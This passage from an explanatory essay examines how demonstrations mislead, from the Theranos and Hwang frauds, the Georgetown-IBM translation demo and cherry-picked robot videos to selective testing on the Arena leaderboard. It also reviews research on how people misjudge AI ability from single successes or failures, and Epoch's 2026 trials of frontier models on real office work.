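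These sources are not equally strong. The SEC's complaint presents one side's case, and Holmes and Theranos settled without admitting or denying it. Edlin spoke under oath, but Atkins (2021), in *Theranos' Test Demo Hid Failures From Investors, Jury Told*, reports his evidence cautiously, saying that someone had set the machines to hide failures "on at least one occasion". It is therefore uncertain how often this happened. The deception of investors is well established, because juries convicted both Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of fraud. In *USA v. Holmes*, an opinion by Judge Nguyen (2025), a US appeals court upheld the convictions and a $452 million repayment order.

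Giving a second sample to a hospital and comparing the results could have misled an investor further. If Theranos had run its sample on a conventional analyser, the two results might well have matched, and the investor would have become more confident in a machine that had not run the test.

### Hwang's stem cells and his dog

Embryonic stem cells come from an embryo a few days old and can grow into any tissue in the body. In 2004 Woo Suk Hwang of Seoul National University reported in the journal *Science* that his team had obtained these cells from a cloned human embryo. To clone an embryo, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with that of a body cell, so the embryo carries the genes of the body cell's donor. In 2005 a second paper in *Science* described 11 stem cell lines, or self-renewing cultures, matched to individual patients. The same year, the team reported in *Nature* that it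 had cloned a dog, an Afghan hound named Snuppy.

Doubts surfaced that November, and the university set up a committee, which investigated from 15 December to 9 January. It tested the claims and found that the 2005 paper's data came from only two cell lines, both grown from ordinary fertilised eggs (committee summary, 2006, reproduced in *El mayor fraude II*). According to McCook, in *Hwang faked results, says panel*, an interim report had dealt with the other nine lines. Contamination had reportedly destroyed four, the team had not confirmed that three were stem cells before it submitted the paper, and there were no records of two.

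The 2004 paper concerned a single line, NT-1. The committee collected 23 samples that were supposed to be NT-1, 20 from Hwang's laboratory and the others from a cell bank, a colleague's laboratory and a hospital. It had three independent centres compare their DNA with that of the woman whose cells the team said it had cloned, and all three got the same results. Eleven of the samples were a different line, grown from a fertilised egg at the hospital. The other 12 matched one another but did not match the woman, although the paper had reported a perfect match.

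The committee then looked for the real source of NT-1 and found another egg donor whose DNA matched it at 40 of 48 markers. A clone would have matched at all 48. At the other eight, the donor had two versions of the marker and NT-1 had only one. This suggested that her egg had begun to divide without sperm or cloning.

Snuppy passed the same kind of test. A clone gets nearly all its DNA from the animal that supplied the body cell, but it gets the small amount in its mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, from the egg. The committee therefore took samples from Snuppy, from Tie, the dog he was supposedly cloned from, and from the egg donor and the surrogate mother. Three centres again analysed the samples, using 27 markers that can distinguish even very inbred dogs, and found that Snuppy was a clone of Tie. According to BioEd Online, Korean newspapers had already reported that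 tests done at Hwang's request proved this. But Hwang's team had by then published invented DNA results, so tests he had requested could not settle the matter.

### What a visitor could have found out

The table applies the five questions from the position of someone who attended the trial, toured Theranos, or visited Hwang's laboratory and saw the dog. For a vaccine or a cell line, the question of whether the system did it unaided becomes whether the stated method produced the result.

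| Question | Pouilly-le-Fort | Theranos | Hwang's stem cells | Hwang's dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen as shown? | Yes: the animals lived or died in view | No: the screen could hide a failure | No: a dish of cells does not reveal its origin | Partly: a live dog, but not proof of cloning |
| Did the stated method do it? | No: the vaccine's preparation was secret | Partly: some samples visibly left the room | No: this needed DNA tests | No: this needed DNA tests |
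| How often does it succeed? | Partly: a full count for the trial, none for earlier tests | No: staff could remove bad results | No: the paper understated the eggs used | No: one dog reveals nothing about failed attempts |
| On what other tasks? | Partly: goats and cattle as well as sheep | No: a few tests from a menu of over 200 | No | No |
| Does it hold in ordinary use? | No: farm results came later | No: patients' samples went to a laboratory out of sight | No: there was no cloned line to use | No |

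Pouilly-le-Fort does best because anyone could see what happened to the sheep and the organisers had set the numbers beforehand. Visitors to Theranos had only one real way to check the demonstration. They could ask to follow their sample when staff carried it out of the room. If staff refused, the visitors would at least have known that the machine on the table was not running the test, though this would not have proved fraud, since laboratories have good reasons to keep people out.

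Visitors to Hwang's laboratory could not have learned the success rate, even from his published figures. Hwang's team reported using 185 human eggs in its 2005 paper, but laboratory notes showed at least 273 for the same work. Many eggs are wasted in cloning, so the number needed for each success largely determines whether cloning could ever become a treatment.

### A true outcome can hide a false method

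The vaccinated sheep at Pouilly-le-Fort did survive, but the audience wrongly credited their survival to oxygen. How much such a mistake matters depends on the claim being judged. The trial was good evidence for a farmer who wanted to know whether Pasteur's laboratory could protect sheep, but a scientist who wanted to know whether oxygen weakens anthrax would have learned nothing about that question and been misled about what to investigate next.

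Theranos had no such fallback, because it was selling the method. Hospitals could already test blood accurately, so an accurate result was worth investing in only if the small machine had produced it from a finger prick. Tesla's party falls between the two cases: the drinks that Optimus poured were real, but investors cared mainly about whether it could work without an operator. Before giving a demonstration any weight, an outsider should ask whether the claim would still be interesting if an existing method had produced the same result. If not, even a carefully checked result proves very little on its own.

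### One verified success does not certify the rest

Snuppy was a remarkable achievement, but he was evidence only of the skills needed to clone a dog, and making a cloned human stem cell line takes more than those. It has three stages: moving a nucleus into an egg, growing the egg into an early embryo, and establishing a lasting line of cells from the embryo. Cloning a dog also requires nuclear transfer and a viable embryo, but then a surrogate mother takes over, and nobody has to establish a cell line. The committee found that the team was very good at nuclear transfer and had apparently grown a few cloned human embryos, mostly in poor condition, but it found no scientific basis for any claim to have completed the third stage.

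Once the committee had exposed the 2005 paper, someone could easily have dismissed the dog as well, and would have been wrong. Many scientists made the opposite mistake and hoped that the 2004 paper would survive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Korean Created No Human Stem Cells*. A proven fraud is a good reason to doubt the same team's other work, but only separate tests could show which of the three claims was true.

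### Why boards and journals missed the frauds

Theranos's board included, at various times, the former US secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger and the general Jim Mattis. Their careers had not taught them how to tell whether a blood test works, and a board depends heavily on what the chief executive chooses to tell it. The person best placed to judge was the laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, who testified that he had warned the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, before the 2013 launch that the device was not ready, according to Dark Daily. Mattis testified that he eventually "didn't know what to believe about Theranos anymore", as Dark Daily's *Former Theranos Lab Director and Staff Testify* reports. Investors who were reassured by the famous directors probably assumed that one of them had checked the machine.

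The reviewers at *Science* had the opposite problem. They could be expected to understand stem cells, but they had only a manuscript to judge, because journals do not normally ask authors to send in their cells. The 2005 paper included the checks a demanding reviewer would want, such as DNA fingerprints, photographs, chromosome analyses and tissue-type matches, and the team had fabricated all of them. Asking for more data would probably have produced more fabrications. The French Academy of Sciences was in a similar position in June 1881, when Pasteur presented his results without specifying how he had made the vaccine. Its members could have asked him, but they did not have his notebook to check his answer against.

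People inside the laboratories had access that the reviewers lacked, and the committee credited young scientists with raising the alarm about Hwang. Outsiders could still question the published photographs and DNA results, and those doubts helped prompt the inquiry into the 2004 paper. Hwang's team had also deposited a sample of NT-1 in the Korean Cell Line Bank to secure a patent. The sample's DNA did not match the pattern printed in *Science*, so anyone allowed to test it could have discovered the discrepancy without entering Hwang's laboratory.

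## What one success says when the demonstrator chose what to show

A viewer may learn very little even from an unedited film with no hidden operator and an accurate description of the method, because whoever made the film chose which attempt to show. A speaker on the HRI Podcast's *Where Are The Robots We Were Promised* (2024) said that Boston Dynamics' robots really did perform the moves in the company's dancing and parkour videos, but in an extremely controlled environment and after failing "a hundred times". The hundred is probably a figure of speech, and viewers don't know the real number.

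Selective display means showing successes while leaving out the failures and the number of attempts. A demonstrator can do this without making a false statement or cutting the film. It can badly weaken the evidence, as a little arithmetic shows.

### Weighing one success

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim. It is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that a company's shirt-folding robot is either weak, succeeding on 5 per cent of attempts, or strong, succeeding on 90 per cent. The company announces that the robot will make a single attempt in public at noon on Tuesday, and the robot folds the shirt. If $E$ is that success, $S$ means that the robot is strong and $W$ that it is weak, then

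$$\frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid W)} = \frac{0.90}{0.05} = 18$$

A viewer updates their belief by multiplying their starting odds by this ratio. Someone who began with even odds (1 to 1) ends at 18 to 1, or a probability of about 95 per cent that the robot is strong. A sceptic who began at 10 per cent ends at 67 per cent. A failure would have lowered the first viewer's probability from 50 per cent to just under 10.

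Now suppose that the company films 50 attempts in private and releases one success. The viewer sees the same footage, but has learned only that at least one attempt out of 50 worked. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

The weak robot's chance of producing a film is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92 per cent, and the strong robot is practically certain to produce one. The ratio is about 1.08, which raises the even-odds viewer's estimate from 50 per cent to 52 and the sceptic's from 10 per cent to just under 11.

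| Attempts behind the film | Chance that the weak robot yields a success | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the robot is strong, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18 | 95% |
| 2 | 10% | 10 | 91% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50 | 92% | 1.08 | 52% |

Viewers rarely know which row applies, and even a modest suspicion that the film was selected weakens the evidence considerably. If a viewer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the film shows the best of 50 attempts and a nine-in-ten chance that it shows the only one, the ratio falls from 18 to under 7. If the company had admitted to 49 failures, the same film would be overwhelming evidence that the robot was weak, so the number of attempts can matter more than anything the film shows.

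This model is simplified, since real systems are not limited to two success rates and a robot that fails once may fail again for the same reason. But it suggests two things to look for. The first is how much time and effort each attempt takes. A team can film attempts on 50 shirts in a day or two, but nobody is likely to drive across America 50 times to get one good trip, so Delphi's drive was less open to this kind of selection than a short clip would be.

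The other is repetition within a single uncut recording. The weak robot folds three shirts in a row only about once in 8,000 tries, so the chance of it doing so in any of 50 recordings is less than 1 per cent. The strong robot would almost certainly do it in at least one. Even though the company chose which recording to show, the strong robot is about 160 times as likely as the weak one to produce such a recording, which makes it much better evidence than a single announced success.

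### What a run of successes leaves open

A run of successes can rule out a very weak system without showing that a system is reliable. Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) describes a significant gap between videos of robots doing chores and proof that the robots can do them reliably and repeatedly. Medical researchers face a similar problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. They use the rule of three: if nothing went wrong in $n$ cases, the true failure rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most about $3/n$.

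The rule follows from similar arithmetic. A system with failure rate $q$ gets through $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-q)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when $q$ is roughly $3/n$. Twenty clean runs therefore allow a failure rate of up to roughly 15 per cent, or about one ruined shirt in seven. (The exact figure is 13.9 per cent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the shortcut only for samples larger than 30.) Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes 300 clean runs. To show that a car is at least as good as the Toyota engineer's, which needs its driver once every 200,000 miles, a tester would need about 600,000 miles without an intervention.

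*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. A robot company that doesn't count a crooked sleeve as a failure will report more clean runs than one that does.

The rule of three also applies only if the tester reports every run. A robot that fails 13.9 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. If its makers film 50 sessions of 20 runs each, they have a 92 per cent chance of at least one perfect session, the same chance the makers of the weak robot had with a single shirt. Long recordings protect well against selection when the system is very weak, but much less when it is mediocre.

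### Choosing a task that the system cannot fail

A demonstrator can also choose the task to fit the system, and then there are no failures to hide. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating Russian into English at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian punched sentences onto cards, and the computer printed them in English a few seconds later. It translated more than 60 sentences, including "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". IBM called the result "an unqualified success" in its press release, *701 Translator* (1954), and the story made the front page of *The New York Times*.

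The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 words, stems and endings. Hutchins reconstructs how it worked in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Each Russian entry had at most two English translations, and number codes determined which one the program chose. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "coal" or "angle". The program made sensible use of Russian grammar by checking the ending that followed, and printed "angle" for *ugla* and "coal" for *uglya*.

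Other codes worked only because of the sentences the organisers had picked. The verb *yavlyayetsya* could be translated as "appears" or "constitutes", depending on a code attached to the word before it. Paul Garvin, the Georgetown linguist who worked out the rules, gave "Vladimir" the code for "appears", which produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". He gave "compounds" the code for "constitutes", which produced "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry". But the subject of that sentence is "science", so the program produced the right translation by checking the code on the wrong word, which Hutchins calls "a bit of trickery".

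The dictionary held only the vocabulary needed for the chosen sentences. None of the sentences was a question, and none contained a negative or a subordinate clause. Very few needed "the" or "a", which are hard for a translation program because Russian has no equivalent. Applying the rule of three to 60 successes gives a failure rate below about 5 per cent. That estimate would be reasonable for more sentences of the same kind but meaningless for sentences from a Russian newspaper. Both a good translation program and one built for these 60 sentences would have translated all of them, so the likelihood ratio between the two was about 1.

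In *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, Hutchins (2004) asks whether the demonstration was a deception. Members of the Georgetown group said it was not, because the program ran and generated the translations from its rules. Hutchins largely accepts this for the chemistry sentences, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes", because a bigger dictionary would have let the program translate others with the same pattern. He does not accept it for the sentences on general subjects, which journalists much preferred to quote, because those depended on entries designed for the occasion.

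The organisers were fairly open about the limits. IBM's press release gave the size of the dictionary and the number of rules, and newspapers repeated both. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. But he also made two estimates that nothing in the demonstration supported. He said that machine translation in important areas of several languages might be an accomplished fact in "five, perhaps three years", and that scientific literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules.

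The US Central Intelligence Agency then funded research at Georgetown, with about $400,000 at first and nearly $1.5 million later. The researchers studied the 1954 method for a few months and abandoned it. In 1966 a National Academies committee appointed to review the field printed some of the 1954 sentences alongside recent machine translations of a Russian article on space biology. One program, essentially a later Georgetown system, had translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets". *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the committee's report, called the early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging".

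As Hutchins points out, the comparison was hard on the later researchers because they were trying to translate real articles. Their output looked worse partly because this task was much harder, so an outsider who compared only the quality of the English would have thought the field had gone backwards. The output was also more useful than it looked. In one test, people reading unedited machine translations of physics papers were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than people reading human translations.

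A layperson who could not have found the problem with *yavlyayetsya* could still have asked to see another sentence. At a conference in England in 1961, a group led by Ariadne Lukjanow, who had recently left Georgetown, showed excellent translations from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The demonstrators refused every request to try other Russian texts. Hutchins regards this as clear deception, and the audience did not need to understand the program to notice the refusal.

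### Testing many models and publishing one

AI developers can choose between versions of a system as well as between attempts and tasks. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to estimate a skill level $\beta$ for each model, on the assumption that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

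It then converts these estimates to a scale like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested several unreleased versions at once under codenames, with no obligation to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider that tested 27 then made one model public, in second place.

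A score depends on both the model's skill and luck in which visitors voted, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The paper is inconsistent about how much a company could gain. It reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. Arena also objected, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because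 a company exploits those margins when it publishes only its best score.

The gain depends on how much the scores vary. If they follow a bell curve, the best of 27 averages about two standard deviations above the mean. The identical copies had margins of roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10, so luck alone would add around 20 points to the best of 27. Arena's 11 points is plausible for scores based on more votes. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would need a standard deviation of about 65, which is possible only if the versions really differ in how well they win votes.

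In that case the best version would keep most of its lead as new votes arrived, and Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good. That is true as long as the public gets that model and winning votes is what the public cares about. Neither condition was clearly met with Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that people could download.

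Companies can also fit a model to the leaderboard by training it on data from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not carry over to a site where people vote. This is a fair reason to doubt that the gain would be as large on the site, but a weaker reason to doubt that there would be a gain.

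Both sides had something at stake. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and Arena, according to its *FAQ*, sells evaluations to AI developers.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of an anonymously tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. If a company wants a score at launch for a model that was available early on Arena, it must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena also lists the models it has retired. But companies may still test several versions and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each provider to perhaps three versions at a time, and the policy does neither.

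The most useful change for outsiders is the fresh votes collected after a model's release. The company can no longer swap in a luckier model by then, so these votes are like the robot's announced attempt at noon on Tuesday. Until they are in, a lead of 10 or 20 points is not worth much attention.

### When one success is enough

One success is enough when the claim is only that something is possible. The rival claim is that the system can never do it, so $p = 0$, and the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts, $1 - (1 - 0)^N$, is zero however large $N$ is. A single authentic success refutes that claim, even after a thousand hidden failures. The Boston Dynamics films show that a robot can do parkour, and Hwang's one verified dog showed that his team could clone a dog. But the success has to be one that luck could not produce, and a program can get a multiple-choice question right by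 chance.

The claim must also be no broader than what happened. Dostert called the 1954 demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. The demonstration proved that a computer could carry out translation rules that researchers had previously tried only on paper, and Hutchins considers this its lasting importance. It did not prove that a computer could translate a book, so people who doubted that in 1954 were not ignoring good evidence, even though computers can do it now.

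How much it matters that an AI can succeed at a task at all depends on the consequences of its failures. If a program writes working code only 5 per cent of the time, but its user can easily test each attempt and discard the bad ones, then 50 attempts will produce something usable about 92 per cent of the time. A criminal who uses AI to look for a way into a computer network also needs only one attempt to work, so a policymaker worried about misuse should take a single selected success seriously. But a passenger in a self-driving car needs to know how often trips go badly, because they cannot discard the bad ones.

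## How viewers misjudge the step from one task to general ability

Suppose a company honestly reports that its robot succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts to fold a shirt. Many viewers will also conclude that the robot could make a bed or pack a suitcase. They may not notice that they are making an extra inference, because it is usually safe to make about people. Someone who can fold a shirt has working hands, knows how cloth behaves and can follow an instruction, all of which help with many other chores, but a robot may have learned only to fold shirts.

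The roboticist Rodney Brooks described this mistake in a 2017 essay on bad predictions about AI. He distinguished performance, how well a system does a particular task, from competence, the wider understanding that a person who did the task that well would normally have. If a stranger says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we can assume that the stranger also knows what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one, and whether people eat them. The captioning programs of the time could produce the same sentence but could not answer any of these questions. Today's leading models can answer all of them, so the abilities that accompany a given skill change from one generation of AI to the next.

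The inference is even more tempting when the machine looks human. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics researcher at Oregon State University and co-founder of Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica that a robot arm doing a dance move may seem "cool", but if a human-shaped robot does the same move, people assume that it "can do all the things that a person who can dance could do". Hurst added that many start-ups exploit this to raise money. He is partly criticising his own company's competitors, but his point about dancing is sound. A robot can perform a rehearsed dance without recognising any objects, a skill it would need to fetch a cup.

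### Hard successes and easy mistakes

A simple example shows why inferring general ability from one task works for people. Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a new pupil is strong or weak at maths, and that strong pupils solve a certain hard problem 60 per cent of the time and weak ones 5 per cent. On an easy problem, the figures are 99 and 80 per cent. A strong pupil is then 12 times as likely as a weak one to solve the hard problem, and a weak pupil is 20 times as likely as a strong one to fail the easy problem.

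Now suppose the two problems are equally difficult for a machine. A strong version solves each one 90 per cent of the time, and a weak version 60 per cent.

| What the viewer sees | If the performer is a pupil | If the performer is this machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the hard problem | 12 to 1 for strong | 1.5 to 1 for strong |
| Fails the hard problem | 2.4 to 1 for weak | 4 to 1 for weak |
| Solves the easy problem | 1.2 to 1 for strong | 1.5 to 1 for strong |
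| Fails the easy problem | 20 to 1 for weak | 4 to 1 for weak |

A viewer who judges an AI system the way they would judge a pupil will be much too impressed when it succeeds at a hard task and much too discouraged when it fails an easy one. They will also be slightly too forgiving when it fails a hard task.

### Experiments on what people expect of an AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people do this. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82 per cent correctly and people 67 per cent, but the problems that people found hard were not noticeably harder for ChatGPT. They then paid 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's results and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant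 predicted the result on one problem, saw how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different one, and could then revise the prediction.

For each ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of a person's chances of solving it by about 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by about 3.2. They expected human difficulty to matter about half as much for ChatGPT as for a person, but it hardly affected ChatGPT's performance. As in the pupil column, they also lost more confidence after a failure on an easy problem and gained more after a success on a hard one. Raux says in MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025) that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes".

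A second experiment tested whether people could learn to avoid this mistake. In each of 60 rounds, participants gave a maths problem to either a person or an AI and found out whether the one they chose had solved it. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both. Participants then decided who should do a final ten problems of each kind. Using people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones would produce about 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 from the AI alone and 10.1 from people alone.

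When the AI had a name and appeared to type out its answers, 34 per cent of participants used it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15 per cent did, and the share who divided the work correctly rose from 55 to 73 per cent. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. The researchers had also chosen the success rates to make overuse likely. Even so, participants who overused the AI lost only about one correct answer in 20, while refusing it altogether would have lost them more than four.

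They found the same pattern outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parents advice. About 900 current or expectant parents saw real conversations in which Dewey had given a useless answer. Half saw mistakes a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. The others saw equally useless answers that no person would give, such as recommending baby food in reply to the same question. Afterwards, 49 per cent of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 per cent of the second. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so the second group was more likely to turn down a good service because its mistakes looked strange. Few people in either group went on to use it (3.3 per cent of the first and 1.3 per cent of the second).

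*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how far people carry a judgement from one subject to another. Its 16,347 questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, in fields from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

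In a pilot with randomly paired questions, people mostly did not change their estimates, so viewers generalise only between some tasks. The researchers then used a program to find pairs more likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 judgements in all. A program trained on these judgements predicted that people would revise their view of a model 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. Some of the revisions were badly wrong. After seeing the model Llama-2 work out an economic quantity, people became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, which it then failed.

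A more capable model can serve its users worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users of the first soon learn to give it only arithmetic, but users of the second may trust it with all of mathematics, including single-variable calculus, where it will fail.

To see whether real models had this problem, the researchers compared eight of them with people's expectations, using the score

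$$y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, $b$ is a person's confidence that it will, and $\alpha$ is how much it matters to be wary of a wrong answer. With $\alpha = 1$, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, came first. With $\alpha = 99$, which describes someone who relies on a model only when at least 99 per cent sure of it, GPT-4 came last. But after rescaling, its score was 0.379 and the best model's was 0.392, a small difference that comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and a program standing in for people. The idea that strong models breed false confidence is plausible, but this is thin evidence for it.

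All the models in these experiments are now old, so their scores are no guide to current AI, but the findings about people have held up better. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, and still expect this after seeing evidence that they do not. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) extended the research from skills to choices. Participants predicted what the model GPT-4o would choose in decision problems, and on average their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used easy and hard versions of everyday tasks, such as writing a thank-you note, and found that people overestimate how much AI helps with the easy versions.

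The error is probably worse when people watch a company's launch video, which none of these participants did. A company that wants to impress people has an incentive to choose a task that is hard for them and easy for its machine.

### High scores and rejected work

In autumn 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might one day look back on the new model GPT-6 Astra as the point when artificial general intelligence arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Outside evaluators objected that the model's record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts.

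GPT-6 Astra's scores were also uneven. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for the model, the highest of any at the time. It scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The overall ranking would have misled someone choosing a model to write software.

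Epoch also tested whether high scores carry over to its own office work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees, and 100 per cent meant that it could safely hand the task over. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, averaged 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not put AI 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it.

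Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design feasible experiments. Even with many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered design, while an Epoch designer given the same task drew a simple one.

An AI model can show good work and bad judgement in the same task. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too small a text allowance, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who could program such an experiment would probably have suspected that the settings were at fault.

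By the time Epoch published a further round in November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including the two that topped the index, met the employee standard.

The trial is good evidence that a high benchmark score does not guarantee acceptable work, but it covers one small employer, which chose and marked the tasks. The result of no passes also leaves out a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed before publishing the October results because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch had a sensible reason for removing the task, but a reader who hears only that AI failed every task will underestimate what it can do there.

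### Dismissing AI because of one failure

A low score on realistic work can mislead people too. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best system scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In mid-2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the figure had "barely moved" and was still below 5 per cent. The July update put Claude Fable 5 at 16.1 per cent, as Import AI (2026) reports. HCAMag's figures covered only the systems tested by the time of its article, but its headline referred to whatever system the reader was using. A system that scores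 16.1 per cent still fails about five projects in six, so in July it was sensible for a company to refuse to hand whole projects to AI, but not to stop checking whether AI had improved.

In October 1903 a well-funded aeroplane built by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River on launch. *The New York Times* commented that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years to develop. The crash was good evidence about Langley's aeroplane, but the newspaper applied it to all aeroplanes, and Wilbur and Orville Wright flew theirs about ten weeks later.

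The Wrights then had a public failure of their own. In May 1904 they invited reporters to a field near Dayton, Ohio, but the engine ran badly, there was little wind, and the aeroplane did not take off. A few days later it made only a short hop in front of a smaller group, and the press largely lost interest. An aeroplane that could fly well on a good day might easily have failed in those conditions, so the reporters could learn little about the design from what they saw. In October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 39 minutes over the same field.

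Many people refused to believe the Wright brothers' claims about their flights. *Scientific American* argued in January 1906 that if the flights had really happened, American reporters would have found out. The Paris edition of the *New York Herald* said that the brothers were "either fliers or liars", and Ernest Archdeacon, a leading figure in French aviation, openly scorned them. It was reasonable to withhold belief, because the Wrights would not show the machine to buyers without a contract and did not fly at all between October 1905 and May 1908. But inventors protecting something valuable would also be secretive, so their secrecy was weak evidence of a bluff. *Scientific American* wrote to people who had watched the flights and changed its mind within months. Archdeacon apologised only after August 1908, when Wilbur circled a racecourse near Le Mans in front of a crowd, in a flight of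 less than two minutes.

### Papers about old models that draw conclusions about AI

Researchers often generalise from one machine to all machines, as the newspaper did with Langley. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It estimates that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. That figure includes both favourable and unfavourable conclusions.

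The models in these papers were also usually behind the best available. The median paper's model scored 10.45 points below the leader on Epoch's index when tested. Claude Opus 4.5, which is one major version later and one tier higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores 7.9 points above it. The true gap may be smaller than 10.45, because only 18.4 per cent of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests and the audit had to estimate the rest. Among 746 papers that gave a date and whose model had a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. But careful researchers may be more likely both to report dates and to use recent models, so the typical gap could be anywhere between the two figures.

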